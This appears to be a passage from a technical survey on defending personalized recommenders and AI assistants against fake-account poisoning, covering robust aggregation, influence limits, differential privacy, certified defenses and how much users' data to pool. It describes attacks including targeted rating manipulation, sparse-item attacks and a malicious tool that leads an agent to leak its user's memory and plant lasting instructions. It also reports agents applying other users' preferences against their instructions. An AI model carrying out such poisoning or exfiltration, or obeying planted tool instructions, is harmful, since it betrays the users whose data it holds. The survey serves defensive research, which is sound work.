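Huang says a single fake account is too difficult to detect, but tested detection only with many accounts. In Huang's experiments, one account generally had at least half the effect of the best attack with 50 accounts. In a dataset of home-improvement products with 1,208 users, one account put the promoted product in the top 50 recommendations for 19.4% of an item-based recommender's users, and the best 50-account attack did so for 29.5%. Against another recommender, one account reached 0.7% of users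 and the best 50-account attack reached 8.1%.

That attack promoted a product to everyone, so its effect could show up in overall statistics. An attack on one person might change only a single list or answer. Hostile accounts would also be a much smaller share of the total. If one of 100,000 accounts is hostile, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest users will flag about 1,000 of them and at most one attacker.

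A provider could instead look for contributors whose influence falls almost entirely on one other person. Nobody appears to have published a test of this, and couples and close colleagues would probably produce the same pattern. Recording which contributions affected each answer may be more practical. If the target complains about an answer, the provider can trace it to the account responsible, though the target has to notice the problem first.

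### Honest users who look like attackers

Detectors that search for unusual behavior can penalize honest users with unusual tastes. For example, a fan of obscure films might rate 20 films that have ten ratings each, and differ from the average by one star every time. This fan's RDMA would be 0.1, which is more than six times the fake account's score before it added ordinary activity and 50 times its score afterwards.

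This also happens with real data. On the DVD review site, Swarup and colleagues ran two general-purpose detectors that flag accounts unlike most others. The detectors flagged 15.5% and 12.7% of all profiles, all belonging to honest users, and missed all 273 fake ones.

Deleting such users' data would also hurt other people, because collaborative filtering makes good recommendations for someone with rare tastes only if it can learn from others who share them. This loss might not show up in average accuracy. In the film tests by Li and colleagues, 34.7% of users had an item they actually chose in their top 50 recommendations with clean data, compared with 34.3% under attack and 34.5% after SemanticShield removed the accounts it flagged.

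Honest users may also coordinate changes to their own data to change what a system learns, which is called algorithmic collective action. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song by a little-known artist. Each fan adds the song to one of their own playlists, at a position chosen by a rule the group has agreed on.

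The researchers took a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had used and trained it on a million Spotify playlists. They measured amplification, the share of recommendation lists in which the song appeared divided by the share of training playlists the fans had changed. Groups with as few as 60 playlists reached an amplification of up to 25 by placing the song directly after a rarely used one. At that level, changing 0.025% of the playlists would put the song in about 0.6% of recommendation lists, 40 times as often as an average song that was equally common in the training data. Small groups that put the song in a random place had almost no effect.

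The side effects were small. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the new recommendations displaced a song the listener would have wanted, and no particular artist lost out. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner argue that such action need not be adversarial and can help artists the system rarely recommends. They also warn that popular artists, or one person who controls many playlists, could use the same strategy.

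A group detector is designed to flag cases where 60 accounts suddenly add the same new song. The data may be the same whether 60 fans agreed to add it or one promoter opened all 60 accounts. A provider can distinguish the two cases by checking whether a different person controls each account. This would protect the fans from being mistaken for fake accounts, but it wouldn't settle whether other listeners should receive recommendations that an organized group has arranged.

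A provider can also lower an account's weight instead of deleting it. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, describe GraphRfi, a recommender that does this during training. It multiplies the error on each user's ratings by the estimated probability that the user is genuine, so suspicious accounts influence the model less. But GraphRfi learns to recognize fake accounts from labels, and it gives large weights to any fakes labeled "normal". The researchers' own method, PDR, treats the labels as uncertain and revises them during training. They report that it works even if the provider has reliably identified only 30% of the fakes.

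Giving marked accounts less weight does less harm to honest users, but it also protects less. In the base-rate example, a marked account has an 8% chance of being fake, so weighting it by its chance of being genuine would leave it with 92% of its influence, whether it belonged to an attacker or a fan of obscure films. Halving the weight of all 1,089 marked accounts would limit the 90 fakes more, but it would also halve the influence of 999 honest people.

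## Limiting how much any contributor can change

A provider that cannot tell an attacker from a fan of obscure films can limit every account's influence. This also limits patient attackers whose accounts look ordinary, but it makes honest users' contributions count for less.

### Caps and robust averages

The simplest limit is a cap on what each account contributes. If a provider counted at most five votes per account on similar prompts, the 200 poisoned votes in the attack by Hillel and colleagues would take 40 accounts. A shared agent memory could return at most one record per contributor, so that an attacker with five false records about a patient would fill one of the three places in the prompt. (Nobody has tested either rule against these attacks, and the false record might still be the only one about that patient.)

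In training, the server can cap the size of each account's update. If an update Δ is longer than a chosen length S, the server shrinks it to that length:

Δ × min(1, S / ‖Δ‖)

In an average over 1,000 accounts, no account then contributes more than S/1,000. But the contributions of many fake accounts still add up.

Robust aggregation combines contributions so that a few extreme ones have little effect on the result. The median takes the middle value, while a trimmed mean drops the few highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose nine honest users submit 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 for a parameter, and one attacker submits 103. The attacker raises the mean from 3 to 13, but the median stays at 3. The median offers less protection when attackers submit values within the honest range. If five honest users submit 1, four submit 5, and two attackers also submit 5, the attackers raise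 the median from 1 to 5.

| Case | Honest average | Mean of all | Median of all | Trimmed mean of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest users roughly agree, one extreme attacker | 3.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Honest users are divided, two ordinary-looking attackers | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The median works perfectly in the first case but badly in the second, where two accounts move it from 1 to 5. The second case matters more for personalized assistants, because their users are often divided.

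Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a definition of robustness that takes disagreement into account. Suppose at most f of n contributions are hostile, where f is less than half of n. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any contributions x₁, …, xₙ and every set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ ‖x_i − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average of the contributions in S and the sum runs over S. In words, the squared error in estimating the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest contributions. The condition has to hold for every possible S because the server doesn't know which contributions are honest.

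No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), where f of the n contributions are hostile. This minimum is about 0.01 if 1% of the contributions are hostile, 0.125 if 10% are, and 2 if 40% are. So if honest users disagree, even the best rule leaves the attacker some influence. The trimmed mean comes close to the minimum when attackers are rare. The median's κ does not fall toward zero as attackers become rarer, because the median of a divided group differs from its average even without an attacker.

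Allouah and colleagues fix this by first applying nearest neighbor mixing, which replaces each contribution with the average of the n − f contributions closest to it, including itself. In the divided example, this turns every 1 into 2.8 and every 5 into 3.7, and the median falls from 5 to 3.7. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) generalizes the step and compares the same rules using a similar coefficient.

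Allouah and colleagues prove that training with a robust rule ends near a point where small changes to the model no longer reduce the honest users' average error. The honest users' data don't contain the attacker's trigger, so a model can satisfy the theorem and still contain a backdoor. This may explain why backdoors got past medians and trimmed means in the federated experiments.

### Items that few people rate

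Robust aggregation assumes that attackers are a minority of those who contribute to a parameter. In a recommender, only the people who have used an item contribute to its embedding. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a server can't take the median over all users, because nearly everyone's update for a given item is zero and the system would learn nothing. It has to take each item's median over only the people who used that item. Attackers can therefore be a tiny minority of all users but a large majority of those who used one item. If 100 of a service's 100,000 accounts are hostile and all of them rate a book that 40 honest users have rated, 71% of the book's ratings are hostile.

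Most items are in this position. In a dataset from the game store Steam, 97% of the games had fewer than 200 interactions. If 5% of the accounts were hostile, each game could receive 197 hostile updates.

Zhang and colleagues developed Spattack, a family of attacks that exploit this weakness to ruin recommendations for everyone. With 3% hostile accounts and no defense, the attacks lowered recommendation quality by 47% to 98%, depending on the dataset, the measure and the version of the attack. In one version, the attackers knew nothing about other users' updates, sent random noise, and touched no more items per account than the most active honest user. On the Steam dataset, the system had to rank the last game each user played among 100 others. The share of users whose game ranked in the top ten fell from 69% to 8%, slightly worse than random ranking would achieve.

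Taking the median of users' updates or capping their size did not solve the problem when 5% of accounts were hostile. Against a graph-based recommender, the attack did more damage with a median than with a plain average. When most of the updates being combined are hostile, they completely determine the median, whereas an average still includes the honest updates.

An attacker who wants to promote one product to one person needs far fewer accounts than these experiments used, because targeting a single obscure item is enough. *DARTS* (2025) studies the promotion of a single item in federated recommendation and proposes a defense inspired by the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all contributions. Any such defense would still work poorly for an item whose contributors are mostly hostile.

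What helps is to start every item at a neutral score and let each account move it by a limited amount. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, require that removing any one voter change an item's score by at most L, so that F hostile voters can change it by at most F · L. They prove that neither the mean nor the median meets this requirement. If only one person has rated an item, both simply return that person's rating. Their alternative, the quadratically regularized median, picks the score z that minimizes

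z² / (2L) + Σ |z − θ_i|

where θ_i are the ratings. The first term pulls the score toward zero, and each rating pulls it toward itself with the same fixed force.

Suppose ratings run from −2 to +2 and L is 0.1. One attacker who rates an unrated product +2 raises its score to only +0.1, and 20 accounts are needed to raise it to +2. If ten honest users have rated the product −1, its score is −1, and 20 attackers rating it +2 raise the score to +1, while an ordinary median would rise to +2. Honest users face the same limit, so a good new product also needs 20 top ratings to reach +2. A related rule by Allouah and colleagues returns the ordinary average once enough people have rated the product, which takes 160 people in this example.

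### A guarantee that grows with the target's history

Yan and Van Roy prove a limit of another kind, in which the target's own ratings provide the protection. It applies to what they call linear collaborative filtering. Such a system learns a probability for every possible combination of ratings, and what it learns from honest and manipulated data together is a weighted average of what it would learn from each:

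P = (1 − r) · P_honest + r · P_fake

where r is the manipulated share of the data. For example, a kernel density estimator looks at every stored history, not just a few neighbors, and gives each one a weight that depends on how well it would have predicted the target's ratings so far. Histories that predict badly lose weight.

The theorem says that the average distortion over the target's first n ratings is at most

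(1/n) · ln(1 / (1 − r))

Distortion here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. P gives any series of ratings at least 1 − r times the probability that P_honest gives it, so the logarithm of P_honest's probability divided by P's can't exceed ln(1/(1 − r)), however long the series is. This limits the total distortion attackers can cause, so the average they can cause shrinks as n grows. The limit holds even if they coordinate and know all the honest data.

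For yes-or-no ratings, the average loss of accuracy is at most the square root of half this limit. With r = 10% and n = 21:

√(½ × (1/21) × ln(1/0.9)) ≈ 0.05

A system that predicts 80% of ratings correctly without manipulation would still predict about 75% correctly in the worst case. To keep the loss to five percentage points, the target has to supply about two ratings if 1% of the data are manipulated and about 139 if half are.

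Nearest-neighbor systems lack this guarantee. In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, each honest user has rated only some of the products. A manipulator copies each honest user's ratings and fills the gaps with false ones. The system can predict a product's rating only from neighbors who have rated it, so it skips honest users who haven't and uses their false copies instead. However many ratings the target has supplied, a third of the neighbors are wrong for every second product, and the typical error stays at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

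The researchers also tested three algorithms on 500 films and 5,000 users from Netflix, with fake profiles making up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training data. The kernel density estimator and a naive Bayes algorithm, which becomes approximately linear as data grow, stayed within the limit. The nearest-neighbor system far exceeded it and also had the largest prediction errors for users with long histories, so robustness did not reduce accuracy in this test.

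The theorem limits only an average over products, so it does not protect a single targeted product. With r = 10%, attackers could concentrate the entire allowed change on one prediction, changing its probability by up to 23 percentage points and leaving the other 20 predictions unchanged.

It doesn't protect one targeted person either, and this gap is wider. The limit is also an average over the histories that honest users typically have, and an attacker who copies one unusual history hardly affects that average. Suppose the honest data give a target's exact history a probability of one in a million. Fake accounts that all copy it make up 0.1% of the data and give it a probability of one half. After seeing the target's ratings, the system assigns the fake data a weight of

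(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 99.8%

Nearly everything the model predicts for the target would then come from the attacker. This calculation follows from the formula for P and is not an experimental result. As in the CoPL example, a longer history protects the target only if it contains ratings the attacker did not foresee.

### Influence that contributors have to earn

A new account could start with almost no influence and gain more by being useful to the target. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an algorithm that does this, the influence limiter. For each target user, it keeps a balance for every other rater:

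1. When someone rates an item, the system records how much the rating changed its prediction for the target.
2. When the target later rates the same item, the system checks whether that change made the prediction better or worse, and adjusts the rater's balance.
3. The system limits the rater's influence on the next item so that the possible damage is no larger than the balance plus a small allowance, c/n.

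Each account can therefore do at most c/n net damage, so an attacker with n fake accounts can do at most c in total. This limit holds even if most raters are dishonest. Raters gain the most influence by rating honestly.

This limits net damage, so a patient attacker can still build up influence through helpful ratings and then use it to do harm. An account that has improved the target's predictions by a total of 0.30 could do 0.31 of damage on a single item if the allowance is 0.01. The target would have had better recommendations in the meantime, but those would hardly make up for a false one about a medicine. The measure also ignores indirect effects on later predictions, which Resnick and Sami consider a serious problem in recommender systems. Finally, it requires the target to rate the same items afterwards, and an assistant's user may never find out whether an answer was right.

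Honest newcomers have to earn influence too, so the system discards some of their information. Resnick and Sami show that the amount discarded per honest rater grows in proportion to log(n/c), and that any system with the same protection must discard about as much in the worst case. With c = 1, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 doubles the loss. If attackers can open unlimited accounts, a robust system has to ignore everyone, because an informed rater looks much like a lucky guesser until they have rated many items. Making accounts harder or more expensive to open makes the system more accurate as well as safer, because the provider can prepare for fewer fakes.

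*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* gives a protocol that limits the damage per malicious user in a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with each other. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

User-level differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a contributor from the trained model, and the same property limits what the contributor can do to the model. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, state the definition. If two datasets D and D′ differ only in one user's data, then for every set E of possible training results,

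Pr[result from D is in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result from D′ is in E] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stronger protection. If k accounts work together, the factor becomes e^(kε). With ε = 1, one account can multiply an outcome's probability by at most 2.7, and five accounts by at most 148.

Suppose that, without an attacker, training has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that recommends a certain clinic to a certain patient. With ε = 1 and ignoring δ, one account could raise that chance to at most 0.27%, and five accounts could raise it to about 15%, a factor of 148. With seven accounts, the limit exceeds 100%, so it gives no protection. With ε = 0.1, it would take 50 accounts to raise the chance by a factor of 148. With ε = 8, the limit for a single account is a factor of almost 3,000.

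This limit, unlike Yan and Van Roy's, applies to every outcome, including one answer to one person. It also covers anything the system computes from the trained model, as long as the attacker cannot change the target's private state in some other way. It does not cover a shared memory that returns other people's records word for word, because that influence does not pass through training.

In the usual method, the server caps the length of each user's update at S, adds up the updates, adds random noise in proportion to S, and divides by the number of users. The noise hides whether any one update was included. Each training round weakens this protection, so a provider that frequently retrains has to track the total ε across all rounds.

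*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) proved that an attacker who can change only k records can't achieve arbitrarily good results against such a system. Xie and colleagues extended the idea to hostile users in federated learning and asked when a prediction is certain to stay the same. For a choice between two labels with average probabilities p_A and p_B, the definition implies (again ignoring δ) that label A stays ahead as long as

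k < ln(p_A / p_B) / (2ε)

If the model favors A by 90% to 10% and ε is 0.5, this guarantees the prediction against two hostile accounts. Reducing ε to 0.1 would raise the number to ten if the probabilities stayed the same. But the added noise makes the model less certain, and if the probabilities became 55% and 45%, the guarantee would cover only one account. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on images and tweets, where moderate privacy increased the number of hostile users the system could provably tolerate and too much privacy reduced it. The number also fell when users' data differed more.

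The limit applies equally to honest users with rare preferences. If only five people on a service want medical answers in a certain dialect, a training method that keeps any five accounts from changing the shared model much also keeps it from learning much from those five. A private adapter for each user could still learn the preference from that user's own data, and its training needs no noise as long as nobody else uses the adapter.

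It matters where the noise enters. In local differential privacy, users' devices add noise before sending anything, so that users don't have to trust the server. The server then scales up its counts to correct for the noise, and a fake account that skips the noise benefits from the correction. Zhan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation*, describe a protocol in which each device reports its user's true choice among d items with probability p = e^ε/(e^ε + d − 1), and each other item with probability q = 1/(e^ε + d − 1). The server estimates how many people chose an item as

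(reports of the item − n · q) / (p − q)

where n is the number of users. With ten items and ε = 1, an honest user who chose the item adds 1 to this estimate on average. A fake account that always reports it adds (1 − q)/(p − q), or 6.2. With 100 items, it adds about 59. Stronger privacy makes this worse, since ε = 0.5 raises the figure for ten items from 6.2 to 14.9.

Zhan and colleagues designed attacks in which a few fake accounts change the ranking of items, focusing on items that were already close to changing places. Existing defenses worked well against attacks that distort item counts but not well enough against these ranking attacks. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) adds that fake users cannot always be detected when they adapt. A product that advertises differential privacy may therefore be easier to manipulate than one without it, if the noise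 is added on users' devices.

### Certificates for single predictions

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, such as 19 hostile accounts, can change a given prediction. One approach is to divide the users into separate groups, train a model on each group's data, and use the answer that most models give. Suppose 70 of 101 models output A and 31 output B. Each account's data reach only one model, so 19 hostile accounts can change at most 19 outputs, which leaves A ahead by 51 to 50.

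The drawback is that each model learns from about 1% of the data. In federated learning, the groups also have to train separately, because the usual averaging would spread one hostile update to all participants. Xie and colleagues mention a federated version that trains as many as 500 models on different subsets of users. Training that many is practical for small classifiers, but hardly for large language models. Voting also requires a short list of possible answers. A provider might use it to decide which of two drafts to show, but it would be hard to use for writing the drafts, because two models rarely write the same paragraph.

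Most certificates also assume that the attacker supplies all the false data before training starts. But someone who votes on an assistant's answers can watch how the model changes and adjust. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, give what they believe is the first general method for certifying a system against such an attacker. They treat the attack as a sequence of decisions and calculate an upper limit on the damage any strategy could do in the long run. A developer can then choose how much noise or regularization to use by weighing that limit against ordinary performance. So far they can compute the limit only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers with two labels. They leave broader kinds of learning to future work, so the method is still far from covering a language model that learns from votes.

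A proof can also depend on data that attackers can supply. According to an abstract listed by the Social Science Research Council, some recommenders use people's "Not Interested" clicks to guarantee a limit on unwanted content, but the vulnerability of these clicks to coordinated behavior is largely unexplored.

### Can a provider make lying pointless?

A provider could also try to remove the incentive to exaggerate. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether preference tuning can be strategyproof when k people's votes train one policy, a way of answering that is the same for everyone.

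In one of their examples, two people each value only one feature of an answer. Call the first person's feature detail and the second's friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on friendliness. If both people are honest, A wins with a total value of 1.0 against 0.75. But if the first person pretends to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail, A's apparent total drops to 0.5 and B wins. The first person's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second person gets nothing.

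Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one dishonest person can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating about a feature that nobody really cares about. They also prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one in which nobody can gain by lying, can do k times worse than the best policy, measured by the average benefit to the k people. With ten people, such a method could achieve as little as a tenth of the possible benefit.

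The proof uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Everyone else may want the opposite of what that voter wants, and the two options may both be worthless to everybody. More data doesn't help, because the problem remains even if the system knows each person's reported preferences exactly.

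The researchers' compromise gives up a little of both goals. Their method estimates how much each person values each feature, along with the uncertainty of the estimate. It takes the median across people for each feature, then picks the policy that does best under the least favorable values within the uncertainty. Exaggeration gains little, because a value that is already above the median doesn't move it by going higher. The possible gain from lying shrinks roughly as √(d/m), where d is the number of features and m is the number of comparisons each person judges. The loss compared with the best policy is at most about

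√(d/k) + k · √(d/m)

up to constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers.

The second term makes this hard to use in a large product. If the number of people doubles, each person has to judge four times as many comparisons to keep that term constant, but most users of an assistant vote rarely. The method also assumes that an answer's value is a weighted sum of known features and that the model can produce any combination of them, but real answers can't be both very short and very detailed.

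Giving each user a separate policy would probably avoid the impossibility result, though this is an inference that Kleine Buening and colleagues do not discuss. Their theorem concerns a single policy that serves everyone. A rule that always follows one voter is terrible for a shared policy but ideal for a personal one if that voter owns it. If each policy learns only from its owner's votes, nobody gains by lying to their own assistant, and nobody can affect anyone else's.

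The difficulty returns when the policies learn from each other. Suppose a system has eight shared adapters for a million users, as CoPL might. Someone whose taste falls between two adapters could exaggerate their votes to move one of them closer to their taste. An attacker who cares about the target's answers rather than their own has an even stronger reason to lie, and the definition of strategyproofness would have to include that motive too. Keeping users' policies fully separate prevents both kinds of manipulation, but a new user's model then has only a handful of votes to learn from.

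Most designs will therefore fall between a private policy and a common one. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini et al., 2024) applies the (f, κ) condition to this choice. It finds that a personal model should give less weight to pooled contributions as the number of hostile contributors grows or as honest users differ more. When the task is simple, training only on the user's own data is often better.

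## Choosing and testing how much to share

A designer can set a separate degree of separation for each of preferences, procedures, votes and memories, and the right degree can change as a user's own data accumulate. The table lists the main options, from the most private to the most open. A "fixed" base model is one the provider does not retrain on users' votes or conversations.

| Design | What an attacker can still reach | What the user gains from others |
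|---|---|---|
| Private everything on a fixed base | The user's own memory, through web pages, emails, links and tools | Only what the base model already contains |
| Shared procedures, private preferences | The way the assistant does a task, for everyone who retrieves the procedure | Methods for tasks the user has never tried |
| Common model with capped contributions | Everyone, though each account can change little; rare subjects are the easiest | A model that has learned from all users' feedback |
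| Borrowing from similar users | One chosen person, through accounts that resemble them | A fair guess at the user's tastes after a few choices |
| Open shared memory | Anyone in the group, within minutes, with a few records | Everything colleagues have told the assistant |

### What separation leaves open

OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0, which makes memory software for agents, already tie each user's long-term memory to an identifier and block all other users from it, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). This does not prevent attacks through tools, the outside programs that an agent calls, for example to check the weather. The researchers built a malicious tool whose replies lead the agent to search its user's memory and send what it finds back to the tool. The replies also leave instructions in the memory, so the attack can resume in later conversations. In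 simulations with agents based on GPT-5-mini, the tool obtained 80% of the stored records when users could trigger it without limit, and 47% after 20 uses.

That attack steals data by changing what a private memory contains. The false memories in *Hidden in Memory* exploit the same weakness and can affect an agent's later actions as well as its answers.

Separation also depends on identifying the user correctly. If a request arrives without a user identifier, Lum and Zhang's system uses the most recently registered session. They warn that a hostile agent could register a session for the target before the real one is registered. The system would then apply its access rule to the wrong person's memories. They have not tested this attack.

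At the open end of the table, OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes shared projects, in which ChatGPT can draw on all the project's chats, files and custom instructions. OpenAI also offers "project-only memory", which keeps a project's chats from drawing on conversations outside it. This setting presumably doesn't separate the members of a shared project from each other. The same person can therefore use both a private memory and an open one in ChatGPT.

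The designs in between differ mainly in whom one account can affect. An account affects everybody slightly when contributions are capped, but it may strongly affect one person when the system borrows from similar users. Tests of CFRAG showed that borrowing brings only a modest gain for users who have some history.

### What sharing is worth

Hu and colleagues used ShareMem, their system for office agents described earlier, to measure the benefit of sharing procedures but not preferences. They first tested it with 20 simulated users on Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks on real websites. The score is the proportion of steps in which the agent picks both the right page element and the right action.

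| Language model | No memory | Private memory | Private memory plus shared procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 36.9% | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 36.8% | 44.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 4-26B | 32.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.1% | 45.3% | 47.6% |

Private memory added 6 to 8 percentage points, and sharing added another 2.35 to 4.10, so most of the gain did not require other users' data.

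The test also favored sharing, because no user had any experience with the websites used in their own tasks. The researchers then redistributed the same experience among the users and repeated the test with Qwen. When users had relevant experience of their own for about half of their tasks, the gain from sharing fell from 4.10 points to 1.30. When they had it for nearly all tasks, the gain disappeared (−0.13 points).

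Mind2Web involves no personal preferences, so Hu and colleagues used two other benchmarks to test sharing preferences as well as procedures. One consists of 771 errands, such as ordering food or booking travel, for 56 users. The other consists of coding tasks in which each user has their own rules. On both benchmarks, all four models had lower average success when agents shared both preferences and procedures than when they shared procedures alone. With Qwen, agents completed 29.1% of the errands when only preferences stayed private and 25.9% when preferences were shared too, below the 26.9% they completed with fully private memory. With Gemini, sharing preferences made a difference of only 0.2 points. Sharing preferences improved some other measures. For example, two models more often succeeded in all three attempts at the same errand.

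The agents could see which user each preference belonged to, and their instructions told them not to apply other people's, but they sometimes did anyway. One agent ordered a hot milk tea for a user who wanted extra ice, because someone else had ordered that drink hot. Another paid for a business-class flight because a different user liked to fly that way. The researchers confirmed this kind of mistake in about 3.4% of the failures in which the agent had seen other users' preferences.

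None of these tests included an attacker. In the closest test, Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, many of which contained mistakes. Private memory lost 1.5 points and ShareMem lost 5.9, which reduced the advantage of sharing to 0.3 points. This doesn't prove private memory is more robust, because in this test it held only experience from other websites and so had less benefit to lose. But if accidental mistakes can remove nearly all the benefit of a shared pool, deliberately harmful procedures could probably make it worse than having no pool.

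A provider can reduce that risk by having someone read the shared procedures, if there are few enough. ShareMem revises and merges entries instead of keeping them all. On the coding tasks, it condensed the histories of 20 users into 40 shared entries in one group, 17 in another and one in a third. A version that only added entries accumulated more than 460 in each group and scored lower in all three. One person can review 40 procedures in an afternoon. However, a merged entry may no longer show who contributed which step, so the provider should record that separately.

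New users lose most from full separation. On a news-sorting task, Sui and colleagues compared private adapters with their own system, which combines shared components and fits only eight numbers to each user. They measured performance with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts rare categories as much as common ones.

| Method | User's history | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | None | 78.3% | 0.536 |
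| Private adapter | One record | 79.3% | 0.536 |
| Shared components | One record | 80.6% | 0.560 |
| Private adapter | Full | 80.1% | 0.556 |
| Shared components | Full | 82.2% | 0.621 |

With one record, a private adapter was barely better than no personalization. The shared components did better with one record than the private adapter did with the user's full history. They also needed much less storage, at a projected 151 megabytes for 1,024 users compared with 8.6 gigabytes for private adapters.

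The same system also illustrates a drawback of pooling. On a film-tagging task, its accuracy was 63.4% without the eight private numbers and 64.5% with them. This small difference supports the earlier inference that those numbers could correct little if the shared components had learned from false data.

There is therefore evidence for both separating users' data and pooling it. Separation gives newcomers a poorly adapted assistant while they are deciding whether to use it, and established users face the same problem when they take up a new subject. Pooling brings most users a gain of a few points but exposes all of them to possible manipulation by strangers. The people who benefit may not be the ones who are harmed. If 1,000 users each complete slightly more web tasks and one of them gets a false answer about a medicine, the average has improved, but that one user has a good reason to object.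 How much to pool depends on how much data the system already has about the user and how bad a wrong answer would be.

### How much weight the pool should get

In *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, Allouah and colleagues calculate the best weight for a simple case. Each user i has a true value that the system estimates from m noisy observations, such as the length of answer the user prefers. The personal estimate is

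(1 − λ) · (the user's own average) + λ · (a robust average over all users)

The collaboration level λ runs from 0, where the system uses only the user's own data, to 1, where it uses only the pool. The best λ is the one that minimizes the researchers' upper bound on the expected squared error:

λ* = A / [(1 + κ) · A + d² + κ · Δ²], with A = (1 − 1/(n − f)) · σ²/m

The terms mean the following:

- σ² is the variance of a single observation, so σ²/m is the noise that remains in the user's own average.
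- n − f is the number of honest users among n users in total. When there are hundreds, A is almost equal to σ²/m.
- d² is the squared distance between this user's true value and the average of the honest users' true values. It is large for someone with unusual tastes.
- Δ² is the average of those squared distances over all honest users, which measures how much people differ.
- κ is the robustness coefficient from the discussion of robust averages, and it grows with the share of hostile users.

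For a typical user, d² equals Δ², and with many honest users the formula reduces to

λ* ≈ (σ²/m) / [(1 + κ) · (σ²/m + Δ²)]

Suppose the noise variance is 225, the variance between users is 4, there are 500 honest users and κ is 0.2. With 20 observations per user, the noise in a user's own average is 225/20 = 11.25, so

λ* ≈ 11.25 / (1.2 × 15.25) ≈ 0.61

With 200 observations, the noise falls to 1.125 and

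λ* ≈ 1.125 / (1.2 × 5.125) ≈ 0.18

So the more data the system has on a user, the less weight it should give the pool. This also limits attackers. If they shift the robust average by 3, the resulting shift is about 1.8 for the user with 20 observations and about 0.55 for the user with 200.

The κ of 0.2 is an assumption, the best value any averaging rule could achieve with about 83 hostile users alongside the 500 honest ones. The other values are the defaults in the researchers' simulations, which had 100 hostile users. With 100, the best possible κ is 0.25, which gives a λ of 0.59 for 20 observations and leaves the λ of 0.18 unchanged. In this example, the amount of data affects λ far more than the exact number of hostile users does.

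People with unusual tastes should rely on the pool less. If a user's true value is 6 (three standard deviations) from the average, the best λ with 20 observations is 0.22 instead of 0.61. But the system can't calculate this distance, because it is still estimating the user's true value. Allouah and colleagues used the average variance for everyone when they calculated λ for their simulations. A provider that did the same would make new users with unusual tastes rely too much on the pool.

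Sharing can be worthwhile even with many attackers. When 150 of 600 simulated users were hostile, the right λ halved the error compared with using only the user's own data. In other experiments, 20 participants trained classifiers for phishing websites and handwritten digits. With three or six hostile participants and little data each, a λ between 0 and 1 gave the best accuracy on the digits. With nine hostile participants, the accuracy of robust averaging with full pooling fell below 50%.

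For classifiers with two labels, their approximate formula is

λ* ≈ (√(D/m) − Φ) / ((f/n) · G²), limited to the range from 0 to 1

where D measures the complexity of the model, Φ is the difference between the user's data and other people's, and G² is how much the honest users' training gradients disagree. If Φ is larger than √(D/m), the best λ is exactly 0 and the user should not share at all. This happens with simple models, long histories and unusual users.

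None of this has been shown to apply to language models. The theory of classifiers assumes a training problem with a single best solution, which neural networks don't have. Every participant runs a separate training process and asks all the others for updates, which would be impractical with a million users. The simulated attackers sent reversed updates to worsen results in general, not to target one person. Applying the classifier formula literally to a language model would also lead to heavy pooling for nearly everyone, because the model's D is enormous compared with one user's data.

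A small λ also gives less protection in a trained model than in an average. As with the penalty in Ditto, when the user's own data have no bearing on a question, the pool alone determines the model's answer, however small λ is. A λ of 0.18 therefore doesn't reduce an attacker's influence to 18% on a subject the user has never raised.

For this reason, it makes more sense to set the weight for each topic than for each user. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) describes a system that judges whether someone is under stress by comparing their sensor readings with stored examples. At the start of a session, all the examples come from other people, but their share falls to about 30% as the wearer's own readings accumulate. When the wearer enters a new phase of the experiment, the system has none of their readings from that phase, so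 the share from others rises again, to about 70% at the first such change. Accuracy was 87.3% with both kinds of example and 78.9% with other people's alone.

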